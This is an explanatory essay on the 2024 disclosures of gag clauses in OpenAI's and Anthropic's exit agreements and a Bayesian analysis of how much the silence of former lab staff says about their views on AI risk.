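# What the Silence of AI Lab Staff Shows About Their Views on Risk

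## What did the 2024 disclosures reveal about gag clauses at AI labs?

A small number of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Senior figures at both have warned that the technology could do catastrophic harm. Outsiders see little of the labs' work, so to judge how large the danger is, or how responsibly a lab behaves, they watch its staff, especially those who leave. Former employees have seen the lab from the inside and are no longer paid by it, so one might expect some of them to speak up if something were badly wrong. When few do, their silence can seem reassuring.

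Inferring former employees' views from their silence assumes that they are free to talk. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the terms of that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from soon afterwards, put the number of former employees under the restriction in the hundreds. A few weeks later it came out that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with safety as its stated purpose, had used similar but milder agreements. The wording of these agreements determines what signers could still say.

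### What each promise forbids

A gag clause is any contract term that limits what a person may say about an employer. The label covers several kinds of promise, and a person can keep one while breaking another.

The most common restriction on what staff can say is the confidentiality agreement, a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. Such agreements are standard at many technology companies (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and staff typically sign them when they join. They cover favorable information as well as criticism, so an engineer who tells friends that the next model finished training early and works well has broken the agreement if that information isn't public. The range of protected information can be very wide. The exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff restates the duty they took on when they joined, and its examples of protected information include trade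 secrets, computer programs, staffing, and "contract provisions and philosophies".

A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. In the cases that came to light in 2024, the labs mostly asked for this promise when someone left. The clause can prohibit criticism that confidentiality agreements and defamation law allow. For example, a former employee would break it by writing that a lab's published safety policy is too weak to stop a dangerous product. She would not breach her confidentiality agreement, because the policy is public, and she would not defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement.

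Some people who sign a nondisparagement clause also promise not to disclose it. For them, saying "I would rather not discuss OpenAI, because I signed an agreement not to criticise it" is a breach, even though the statement contains no criticism and no technical secret. They can't warn listeners to discount their silence, as they could under an ordinary nondisparagement clause, so they have to decline in words that someone with no complaints might also use.

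### Why vested equity gives a company leverage

Young technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the ownership or profits of the firm. Employees earn this equity in stages, and the part they have already earned is called vested. OpenAI's vesting schedule appears in its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of a holding company for staff equity. A quarter of a grant vests on the first anniversary, with nothing before then, and the rest vests in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone with a grant of 4,800 units would thus have 1,200 vested units after a year and gain another 100 each month. If she resigned after two years, she would have 2,400 vested units and the rest would lapse.

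Employees who leave a company normally lose the unvested half of their equity and expect to, but they don't expect to lose the vested half. Vox, the news site that broke the OpenAI story, reported that employees tend to think of vested equity as theirs and would no more expect a company to take it back than to reclaim last year's salary. Business Insider had described pay at OpenAI as a flat base salary of $300,000 plus a yearly grant of around $500,000 in profit participation units, the company's form of equity, which would make equity about five-eighths of a year's pay. With OpenAI then valued at about $80 billion, a departing employee could have millions of dollars at stake.

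The Aestas agreement shows more than one way OpenAI could put that money at risk. The most direct is to cancel the units. Under section 7.5(c), a member who leaves has 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company. If the member does not, the company reduces the units to zero, including vested ones, and can demand back any distributions it has paid on them since the departure. A general release is ordinarily just a waiver of the right to sue over past events, so a new recruit who read the section carefully would have had no reason to see a gag clause in it. But the section also requires the release to be in a form acceptable to the company, so OpenAI could decide later what else to include.

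Barring the sale of units is less conspicuous. OpenAI is private, so its staff could sell their units only when the company arranged a tender offer, an occasional event at which approved buyers purchase units from current and former employees. Section 7.9 lets the holding company's manager, an OpenAI entity with Altman as its chief executive, set the timing, the price and who may take part. A former employee who is left out still owns the units but may be unable to sell them for years, if ever. OpenAI also reserved the right to buy out a departed member at fair market value whenever it chose. That power is gentler, but using it would end the member's stake in any later growth.

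Both threats discourage speech in the same way. An employee with several years of earnings at stake may decide against publishing a critical blog post if they believe the company might carry out the threat, even if it never does or never intended to.

### OpenAI, May 2024

Two of OpenAI's best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the two men led the team working on how to control future superhuman systems. Leike's first public message was "I resigned". Other former employees were saying almost nothing, and outsiders began to guess at the reasons. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) offered an explanation in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen OpenAI's exit agreement and reported that it barred departing employees for life from criticising the company or even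 acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Piper named one person who had refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected to lose his.

After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

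Vox later published three versions of the exit papers, so readers can check the reporting against the text. One set, given to an employee who had resigned voluntarily in 2024, consists of a letter and a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs titled "General Release". In the letter, OpenAI told the employee that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Under paragraph 1 of the contract, the employee keeps the vested units in return for signing. OpenAI offered no new money, and most employees would have said they already owned the units.

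In paragraph 14, the employee promises not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Because the promise covers disparaging statements as well as defamatory ones, a true statement can breach it. It also protects OpenAI's officers, directors, equity holders and affiliates, so a remark about an executive's honesty could breach it, as could one about safety testing. The promise has no end date. It has exceptions for court orders, legal duties, and rights that US labour law does not let employees sign away, such as acting together with colleagues over working conditions. None of these exceptions would obviously cover an essay arguing that the company takes too many risks with AI.

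Paragraph 10 requires the employee to "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement "completely confidential", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. If one of those people discloses the terms, the employee is liable. The published wording is slightly narrower than Piper's summary, since it covers the terms and the settlement amount but does not expressly mention the existence of the agreement. A former employee could perhaps have said "I signed some exit paperwork" without a breach. The difference hardly matters for interpreting someone's silence, because an outsider would need to know about the promise not to criticise, which is itself one of the confidential terms.

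Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proves that an employee broke these promises, it may recover whatever it gave the employee under the agreement, plus its legal fees. The vested units were the only thing it gave, so it could take those back. Employees who signed could therefore still lose their equity if they broke the promises at any time while they held it. An arbitrator, rather than a court, would decide any dispute over a breach.

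On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never clawed any back. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called it one of the few things that had truly embarrassed him in running OpenAI. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and said the company was already changing its standard paperwork.

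Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, made that account harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a leaked message that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. Yet Kwon and the head of personnel had both signed the letter with the 60-day warning. The release named Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as the company's signatory. The Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 contained the cancellation rule, and every signature on its last page was Altman's. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the document without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, but Kwon sent an apology for the distress the company had caused.

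The signatures do not settle what Altman knew. The contract he signed is more than fifty pages long, the cancellation rule takes up one paragraph, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But the rule is in plain language and concerns the pay of nearly everyone he employed. The contract also contains nothing about criticism. It requires a general release of claims, and the nondisparagement clause is in a different document, for Lightcap to sign. So the evidence counts fairly strongly against the claim that the company's leaders were unaware of the threat to equity, and less strongly against the claim that Altman was unaware of the gag clause.

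Vox also had emails and later drafts that showed how OpenAI dealt with people who hesitated to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had only seven days to sign the release before it became void. One person asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the deadline stood. A second asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was doing things by the book. Vox reported that most departing employees gave in. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening already-vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

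One former employee who did not give in hired a lawyer. In the next papers it sent him, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that he would be ineligible for future tender offers if he did not sign. This fits with Altman's statement that the company had never clawed anything back, but it would have left the man with equity he could not sell. An OpenAI spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", which addresses people who join a competitor but not people who refuse to sign.

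In a fuller statement to Vox the same evening, OpenAI said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former employees. According to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, the company told them that, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, and it would not enforce any nondisparagement or non-solicitation terms they might have agreed to. (A non-solicitation term is a promise not to recruit former colleagues or clients.) A spokesperson told CNBC, "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now."

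This was a large concession, made within a week of the first article, but OpenAI left mutual non-disparagement clauses in force, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mutual terms usually come out of negotiation, so the people most likely to have them are senior departing employees with some bargaining power, who also tend to know the most. Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force, so a released employee could now write that OpenAI was reckless but could not support the charge with non-public information.

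It is less clear whether OpenAI also released former employees from their promise to keep the exit terms secret. CNBC's account of the memo mentions nondisparagement and non-solicitation, and under paragraph 19 of OpenAI's exit contract, waiving one provision does not waive another unless the company expressly says so. On a strict reading, someone who was now free to criticise OpenAI might still have been barred from disclosing the terms. OpenAI seems unlikely to have sued over a clause it had just publicly apologised for, but a cautious former employee could have noticed the risk. Piper noted that OpenAI had also not promised to let people sell their equity regardless of whether they had signed or criticised the company. The Aestas agreement still let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers.

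### Anthropic, June and July 2024

Piper's articles concerned one company, but at the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, wrote there that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he was confident, from private information he could not share, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to disparage the company or tell anyone about the promise. This was thin evidence on its own, since he provided no document and named no witness. But better evidence is hard to get when a clause is secret, because people with first-hand knowledge would break their agreements by providing it.

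Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied on the forum within days and confirmed much of the claim. Anthropic had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, and that nobody had risked losing vested equity by criticising it. Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, after the OpenAI story but before Habryka's post. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He added that the company would not enforce the terms against signers who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic.

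Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic before moving to Google DeepMind, objected to the word "unclear". He wrote that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or its terms. He could say this because Anthropic had since released him. His first-hand testimony contradicts Anthropic's description of its own contracts and establishes that at least one of the company's clauses was fully concealed, though not how many were.

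Anthropic's terms differed from OpenAI's mainly in what an employee lost by refusing them. An employee who refused Anthropic's terms gave up severance, which is money offered on top of what they had already earned, and kept all their vested shares. At OpenAI, the employee stood to lose the vested equity itself, often the greater part of several years' pay. American companies commonly pay for promises of silence, and lawyers who called OpenAI's threat unusual would probably not have said the same of a severance deal. Anthropic's terms may also have affected a smaller share of departing employees, since companies tend to offer severance to only some of them, whereas OpenAI required a release from anyone who had vested units.

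Anthropic did no better in other respects. A severance payment can still be enough to buy silence, and a concealed clause hides that silence regardless of the amount paid. McCandlish's assurance was also narrower than OpenAI's, since he promised not to enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. Someone whose complaint was about Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff would have had less to rely on. Anyone can read the OpenAI contracts, but the evidence about Anthropic consists of statements by a co-founder and a former employee, who agree on the main facts but disagree about how plainly the contracts imposed secrecy.

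### The complaint to the securities regulator

It emerged in July 2024 that unnamed whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. An SEC rule bars anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements violated this rule. They said that the nondisparagement terms made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive the rewards the law offers to whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures.

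These are allegations, and they concern a wider set of agreements than the exit contract that Vox published. That contract gives them mixed support. In paragraph 5, OpenAI stated that nothing in the agreement prevented the employee from filing charges with any state or federal agency or giving it information, which goes against the idea of a flat ban. In the same paragraph, the employee waives any money that might result if an agency pursued a claim on his or her behalf. This waiver probably does not cover SEC rewards, because the SEC pays them from its own fund for information about violations and does not sue on the informant's behalf. But a departing engineer with seven days to sign might easily have read it as a waiver of all such money. Paragraph 12 then forbids any disclosure of proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, and does not repeat the exception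 for agencies. A lawyer could reconcile the two paragraphs, but an employee reading them alone could reasonably have concluded that it was safest to tell nobody anything.

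## When does someone's silence count as evidence?

An outsider who takes comfort from the silence of former lab employees is making an argument from silence, which means concluding that something is not so because a source did not say it. Historians often argue this way. If a chronicler set out to list every siege of a war and does not mention a particular one, later readers have some reason to doubt that it took place. The inference depends on three premises that people seldom check: the source would have known, the source would have said so, and we would have heard about it.

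*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) reports the conditions that John Lange set out in 1966 for relying on an argument from silence. There must be a surviving document that does not mention the event, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. Few documents meet these conditions, because most writers leave out a great deal of what they know. Paul of Tarsus wrote extensively about Jesus, but his letters contain no parables, no virgin birth and no trial. He may never have heard of these things, or he may have known all of them and had no occasion to write them down. Duncan doubts that anyone can put a number on how likely Paul was to mention them. Lange concluded that arguments from silence are suggestive at best and that historians must judge each one on its details.

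Lange's conditions assume that the historian already has the document. With living sources, we also have to ask whether their words would have reached us. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, studies this question in a book chapter named after an everyday thought, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In an essay for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had received little coverage. The same reasoning works well for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who has not heard of its collapse can assume that it is still standing.

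Goldberg's explanation for the difference is that the friend's assumptions about the news hold for the tower but fail for poverty statistics. People who reason this way assume that the facts are easy to observe, that reporters are competent and would succeed in publishing what they find, and that they themselves would come across the report. Goldberg uses the term "epistemic coverage" for having sources a person can rely on in this way, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the idea to work out which inferences from absence are reliable. Where coverage is poor, as it may be for conditions in a local prison, a person who trusts the absence of news keeps believing what they believed before.

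### How far silence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the strength of an argument from silence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more credible, a ratio below 1 makes it less credible, and a ratio of 1 leaves its credibility unchanged.

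In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a horse disappears from a stable at night and the stable's dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Suppose he initially considers a stranger and someone the dog knows equally likely, so the odds on a stranger are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the dog stays quiet for one in ten strangers and nine in ten people it knows. The likelihood ratio of its silence for a stranger is then 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth. The odds fall to 1 to 9, and the probability that a stranger took the horse drops from 50% to 10%.

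Now suppose the dog is old and placid and stays quiet for nine strangers in ten as well. Holmes would still expect silence if the thief was a familiar person, but he would expect it just as much if the thief was a stranger, so the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 50%. People who say that the quiet of a lab's staff is "what you would expect if everything were fine" have estimated only one of the two probabilities. They also need to estimate how likely the same quiet would be if things were going badly.

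In 2014 the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a way to estimate that missing probability. Milstead explains and extends the method in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). It multiplies the probability that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, the probability that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and the probability that the record would have survived and become known. The product is the approximate chance that we would have a report if the event happened. Milstead starts from an even chance that the event happened and assumes that a false report is very unlikely. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, we would have a report about 73% of the time, and its absence raises the probability that nothing happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, we would have a report only about 30% of the time, and its absence raises the probability that nothing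 happened to less than 60%. An argument from silence can therefore be nearly worthless even when each of its premises is twice as likely to be true as false.

An argument from silence weakens further when we infer one person's silence from another's. Milstead's main example is an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity, that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later church historian Eusebius, who discusses Papias and does not say that he mentioned them. The argument assumes that Papias would have noticed, recorded and transmitted the relevant fact, and that Eusebius would have done the same, so there are six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, the probability of Cassels's conclusion still rises from 50% to 79%, but if each is 0.6, it rises only to about 51%.

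None of these figures was measured, and Lange doubted that they could be. A historical event may be the only one of its kind, so nobody can count how often writers report such events, and he thought historians would have to keep relying on hunches. Duncan similarly complains that Bayesian treatments cannot produce a number without numbers to start from. He argues that, in practice, audiences accept an argument from silence because they trust the expert making it. Nobody in "Silver Blaze" asks Holmes whether the dog was asleep, drugged or quietened with food. Milstead suggests trying the highest and lowest figures that a reasonable person could defend. This seems the right use of the formula, because if even generous figures barely change the conclusion, there is no need to settle on exact ones.

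### The teapot and the silent partner

Silence can also make an accusation more credible. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) begins with two contrasting cases. The first is Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which supposedly orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Nobody can disprove that it exists, but that is no reason to believe in it. In the second, a person confronts their partner about a suspected affair and gets no reply. Most people would find the lack of a denial damning.

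Both arguments rest on the absence of evidence against a claim, but their likelihood ratios differ. We would have no sightings of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the ratio is 1 and the lack of sightings isn't evidence either way. People are right to disbelieve in the teapot, but only because it was already so improbable. The partner's silence is more probable if the accusation is true, because a faithful partner would almost certainly deny the affair, while an unfaithful one who dislikes lying might say nothing.

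What a silence means therefore depends on what the person would have liked to say. The partner would have liked to say "no", and not saying it suggests that "no" would have been a lie. Someone with a grudge would have liked to say "yes", so their silence suggests that they had nothing true to report. If a lab's critics and its spokespeople are both silent on the same question, their silences can be evidence for opposite answers.

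### The experiments by Young, Madsen and Yousefi

Young and colleagues turned this idea into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The source's belief depends on whether the claim is true and on the source's expertise. In the model, an expert believes the truth and a non-expert has no belief. The source also has a bias, with a direction (for or against the claim) and an intensity. The last input is the accuracy constraint, which is how much accuracy matters in the setting. It is stronger in court than at a party, because lying in court is riskier.

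These variables determine what the source says. Sources with little bias state what they believe, or say nothing if they have no belief. Strongly biased sources state their belief when it suits their bias. When it doesn't, they lie if the accuracy constraint is low and keep quiet if it is high. A listener can therefore use the network to infer from silence how likely the claim is. Silence makes the claim less likely if the source was biased towards it, and more likely if the source was biased against it. Both effects are stronger when the accuracy constraint is stricter, and weaker when the source may be ignorant, because ignorance could also explain the silence.

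In Study 1, 325 British participants each read eight short dialogues about an imaginary country's tax reforms. In each dialogue, one character tells another that a politician ignored a question about the reforms, and the participant rates from 0 to 100 what the listener ought to believe about them. The eight dialogues covered every combination of three features. The politician was either the minister in charge of the country's finances or a very junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The politician was asked either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth or whether they had worsened its debt, and a member of the government would like to answer yes to the first and no to the second.

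Participants interpreted the silences as the model predicts. Silence about the good news made them doubt it, and silence about the bad news made them believe it. They drew stronger conclusions from the minister's silence than from the junior politician's, and from silence in Parliament than from silence in the street. A separate group of 49 people estimated how biased, knowledgeable and constrained such politicians would be, without hearing about any silence. Young and colleagues fed those estimates into the network and compared its predictions with the average answer in each of the eight conditions. The predictions accounted for 98% of the variance between the averages.

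The fit is remarkably close, but it is to only eight numbers. Much of the variation between them comes from whether the politician was avoiding good or bad news, so a cruder model that got only the direction right might also have done fairly well. Averaging also hides wide disagreement within the second group about how biased or knowledgeable a politician would be. The study is still good evidence that people interpret silence in a roughly Bayesian way. But because the country is imaginary, there is no fact about whether its reforms worked, so the study can't show how often those interpretations are right.

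Study 2, which Young and colleagues ran before Study 1, was set in a workplace. Keith says nothing when someone asks him whether his colleague Carl has committed some misdemeanour, such as embezzling money or leaking documents to a competitor. The scenarios varied whether Keith was Carl's friend or enemy, whether he worked with Carl every day or rarely saw him, and whether he was asked at an official enquiry or at a company party. A programming error cut participants off at random points. Of 212 people, 27 left no data, and the other 185 gave 939 judgements instead of the intended 1,696. Because the losses were random, they mainly make the results less precise. Young and colleagues also preregistered the study with a slightly different version of the model, so they acknowledge that it is weaker evidence for the present one.

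When Keith was Carl's friend, the results followed the model, and his silence counted against Carl most when he knew Carl's work well and was speaking at an enquiry. The results didn't follow the model when Keith was an enemy. An enemy who works beside Carl every day and says nothing against him at an official enquiry presumably has nothing to report, so his silence should have reassured participants most. Instead, they were more reassured when the enemy rarely saw Carl, and when he was silent at the party rather than the enquiry.

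Young and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about loyalty. Keith might fear reprisals from his other colleagues for getting Carl into trouble, especially at a party or if he barely knew what Carl had done. But if loyalty would have kept Keith quiet at the party regardless of what Carl had done, it seems his silence there should have reassured people less, and it reassured them more. Young and colleagues say they have not found a version of the model that includes loyalty and reproduces the results. This gap in the model matters for AI labs because a former employee with a grievance and inside knowledge is more like Carl's enemy than like a finance minister.

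### Constraints that have nothing to do with truth

Silence is informative in the model because the only constraint on speech is accuracy, so people are free to say anything true. A nondisparagement clause stops true criticism as well as false. A former employee might know whether her lab is reckless and very much want to say that it is, but refuse to say anything untrue. Under the model's rules, she would stay quiet only if the lab were careful, so her silence would prove that it is. If she has signed a promise not to criticise the lab, she may stay quiet either way.

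Young and colleagues recognise the limitation. They say a fuller model might include constraints such as total bans on speech, and they suggest adding a variable for any overriding reason to stay silent, such as ongoing legal proceedings. A listener would then need to estimate how likely that reason was to be present and how strongly it constrained the speaker.

Holmes's dog shows the effect of such a variable. The alert dog is quiet for one stranger in ten, but if the stable hands muzzle it on half of all nights, chosen at random, it is silent on those nights whoever comes. If Holmes does not know whether the muzzle was on, he has to average over the two possibilities. The chance of silence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, with a stranger and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.95, with a familiar visitor. The probability that the thief was a stranger therefore falls only from 50% to about 37%, where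 without the muzzle it fell to 10%. If Holmes then learns that the muzzle was on, the probability returns to 50%.

When an observation has two possible causes, learning that one of them was present reduces the support it gives to the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. If Holmes learned that the dog had been asleep or muzzled, its silence would no longer suggest that it knew the thief, because it would have been silent whoever came. A gag clause weakens the evidence from an employee's silence in much the same way as ignorance does. But unlike an employee who knows nothing, one bound by a gag clause may tell us what they know once it is lifted.

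A gag clause doesn't prevent all criticism, because a person can refuse to sign it, as Daniel Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, or sign it and then break it. Some criticism would therefore get through, and more would if the problems were grave, so the silence of people under such a clause still has some value as evidence. But if signers may not mention the clause, listeners have to guess whether a silent person is bound by one.

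### Would a lab employee have known, spoken and been heard?

Whether a lab employee would have known that a claim was true depends on the claim. If the claim is that a lab released a product after skipping a safety test it had promised to run, the people responsible for testing would know. An engineer who maintains the billing system might not, and someone who left the year before would have no direct knowledge. Lange's requirement that the source could not have overlooked the event would exclude much of the staff. A count of several hundred silent former employees therefore overstates how many would have known and stayed silent, perhaps by a lot.

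Even without a gag clause, the claim that an informed employee would have spoken is harder to defend. Unlike Lange's ideal author, who set out to write a complete list, a departing employee has not set out to give a full account of their views. Jan Leike's "I resigned," for example, gave readers no grounds to treat it as a full account of his opinions. People have many ordinary reasons to leave quietly, and a nondisparagement clause backed by a threat to vested equity adds a strong one.

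Confidentiality agreements can also make it seem that people who do speak lack good reasons for their claims. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann 2017) shows that, under certain conditions, the absence of an argument for a claim is itself a good argument against it. But if a former employee calls a lab reckless and gives no details, her failure to give them is only weak evidence that she has no good reasons, because those reasons may consist of non-public information that she has promised not to reveal.

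Whether the public would have heard a complaint depends on who made it and to whom. A famous researcher who complains on X will reach reporters within hours. A little-known engineer may complain to a manager, a friend or a regulator, and the public may learn of it late or never. For example, somebody had evidently told Oliver Habryka about Anthropic's severance terms before the public heard anything. Someone who relied on newspapers and never read LessWrong could easily have missed his post about them. Like Cassels, that reader would be inferring what employees think from what reporters have not written.

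Even without a gag clause, one person's silence is weak evidence, as some rough figures show. If the lab skipped the test, there might be an 80% chance that a particular employee would have known, a 50% chance that she would then have said so publicly, and an 80% chance that we would then have heard. Together, these give a 32% chance that a skipped test would have led to a report we heard. If we began with an even chance that the lab skipped the test, and she would certainly have said nothing had it run the test, her silence lowers that chance to about 40%. Silence from more employees would lower it further, but only to the extent that their silences have separate causes, and a single standard contract could explain them all.

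## How should the 2024 disclosures have changed earlier readings of silence?

Suppose that in early 2024 an outsider noticed that fifty people had left a lab and none had publicly criticised its safety work. If all fifty had signed the same contract forbidding criticism, their silence would be hardly any stronger as evidence of their views than one person's silence.

### Fifty silences with one cause

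Let H be the hypothesis that serious safety criticisms are common among a lab's staff, and let n be the number of people who have left without voicing any. Let q be the chance that a given one of them would have criticised the lab publicly if H were true and she were free to speak. It combines the chances that she would have known of a problem, spoken about it and reached an audience. Let g be the chance that a shared gag clause keeps all n people quiet. Suppose that nobody criticises the lab if H is false.

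If H is true, complete silence can come about in two ways. With probability g there is a common clause, and everyone is silent for certain. With probability 1 − g there is no such clause, and each person separately stays quiet with probability 1 − q, so all of them do with probability (1 − q)^n. Adding the two gives

P(all silent | H) = g + (1 − g)(1 − q)^n

If H is false, everyone is silent with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of not-H is 1 divided by the expression above. As more people leave, (1 − q)^n shrinks towards zero but g stays the same, so the expression never falls below g and the ratio never exceeds 1/g. If the chance of a common clause is one in ten, silence can favour not-H by at most 10 to 1, however many people leave.

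With q set at 0.1 and even odds at the start, the odds against H after complete silence come out as follows.

| Silent leavers | g = 0 | g = 0.01 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50 | 194 to 1 | 66 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 500 | about 8 × 10^22 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

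An outsider who rules out a common clause and sees fifty silent leavers puts the odds against H at 194 to 1, which gives H a probability of about 0.5%. Even a 1% chance of a clause cuts those odds by about two-thirds, to 66 to 1. If she thinks a clause is 10% likely, the probability of H is about 9.5%. If she thinks a clause is 90% likely, the probability of H is 47%, and the fifty silences have barely changed her estimate.

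These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured q for any lab, but the 1/g limit holds whatever q is. It also holds if some people criticise a lab when H is false, because that makes silence less informative and lowers the ratio.

The same formula appears in *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which considers a program that checks whether a number is prime. Each round of the test wrongly passes a non-prime number at most one time in four, so the chance that such a number passes k rounds should be at most 4^−k. But a stray memory error could make the program pass every number. If that happens with probability p_f, the chance of a wrong pass becomes 4^−k(1 − p_f) + p_f, which never falls below p_f. For a program that has been in memory for a month, Gunn and colleagues estimate p_f at 2.6 × 10^−13. This is more than 2^80 times the error rate that cryptographers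 were aiming for, and running more rounds doesn't reduce p_f.

Their other examples show that too much agreement can lower confidence in a conclusion. They assume that a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. Confidence in his guilt then never reaches 95%, and it begins to fall after three unanimous identifications because a long run of agreement makes a faulty line-up the more likely explanation.

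The same is true of silence about a lab, since even a careful lab has a few disgruntled former staff. Suppose g is 0.1 and each leaver who is free to speak has a 1% chance of publicly criticising the lab's safety even if H is false. Fifty silent leavers then favour not-H by 6.2 to 1, but five hundred favour it by only 1.06 to 1, because silence on that scale would be surprising at any company whose former staff could talk. By then the probability of a common clause has risen from 10% to about 97%. An outsider who saw the number of silent leavers grow into the hundreds should therefore have become less reassured and more suspicious that they had signed such a clause.

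In practice, some people also speak despite a gag clause. If each person under the clause still has a 1% chance of speaking when H is true, the first term of the formula becomes g × 0.99^n. With fifty leavers and g at 0.9, the odds against H are about 1.8 to 1 instead of 1.1 to 1, and H has a probability of 35%.

In principle, leaks also remove the 1/g limit, but the limit is still a better guide than the 169 to 1 that the same calculation gives for five hundred leavers. That figure is hard to believe because the calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to break the contract. People who signed the same agreement would have heard similar legal advice and watched the same few colleagues to see whether anyone got away with speaking, so their fear has a common cause too.

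### Returning to the starting point

Suppose an outsider started at even odds, didn't consider gag clauses, and moved to 194 to 1 against H because fifty staff members were silent. She then learns that all fifty had signed a promise not to criticise the lab. If the promise was effective, g and the likelihood ratio are both 1, so she should return to 50%, even though she has learned nothing new about the lab's safety work.

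How much a reader should have revised her view in 2024 depends on how much she had relied on silence. Someone who had always thought that few people criticise a former employer might have put q at 0.02. Fifty silences would then have favoured not-H by only 2.7 to 1, so losing that evidence would require a modest correction. Someone whose confidence rested on published test results or private conversations with staff had no reason to revise it because of the disclosures.

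It would be easy, but mistaken, to infer hundreds of suppressed warnings from the news that hundreds of people may have signed away their right to criticise OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* correctly said that the leavers' silence was "easy to misinterpret as evidence that they didn't have notable criticisms", but it doesn't follow that they did have them. An effective clause keeps contented and alarmed leavers equally quiet, so silence alone gives an outsider no reason to put the chance that a leaver had notable criticisms above 50%.

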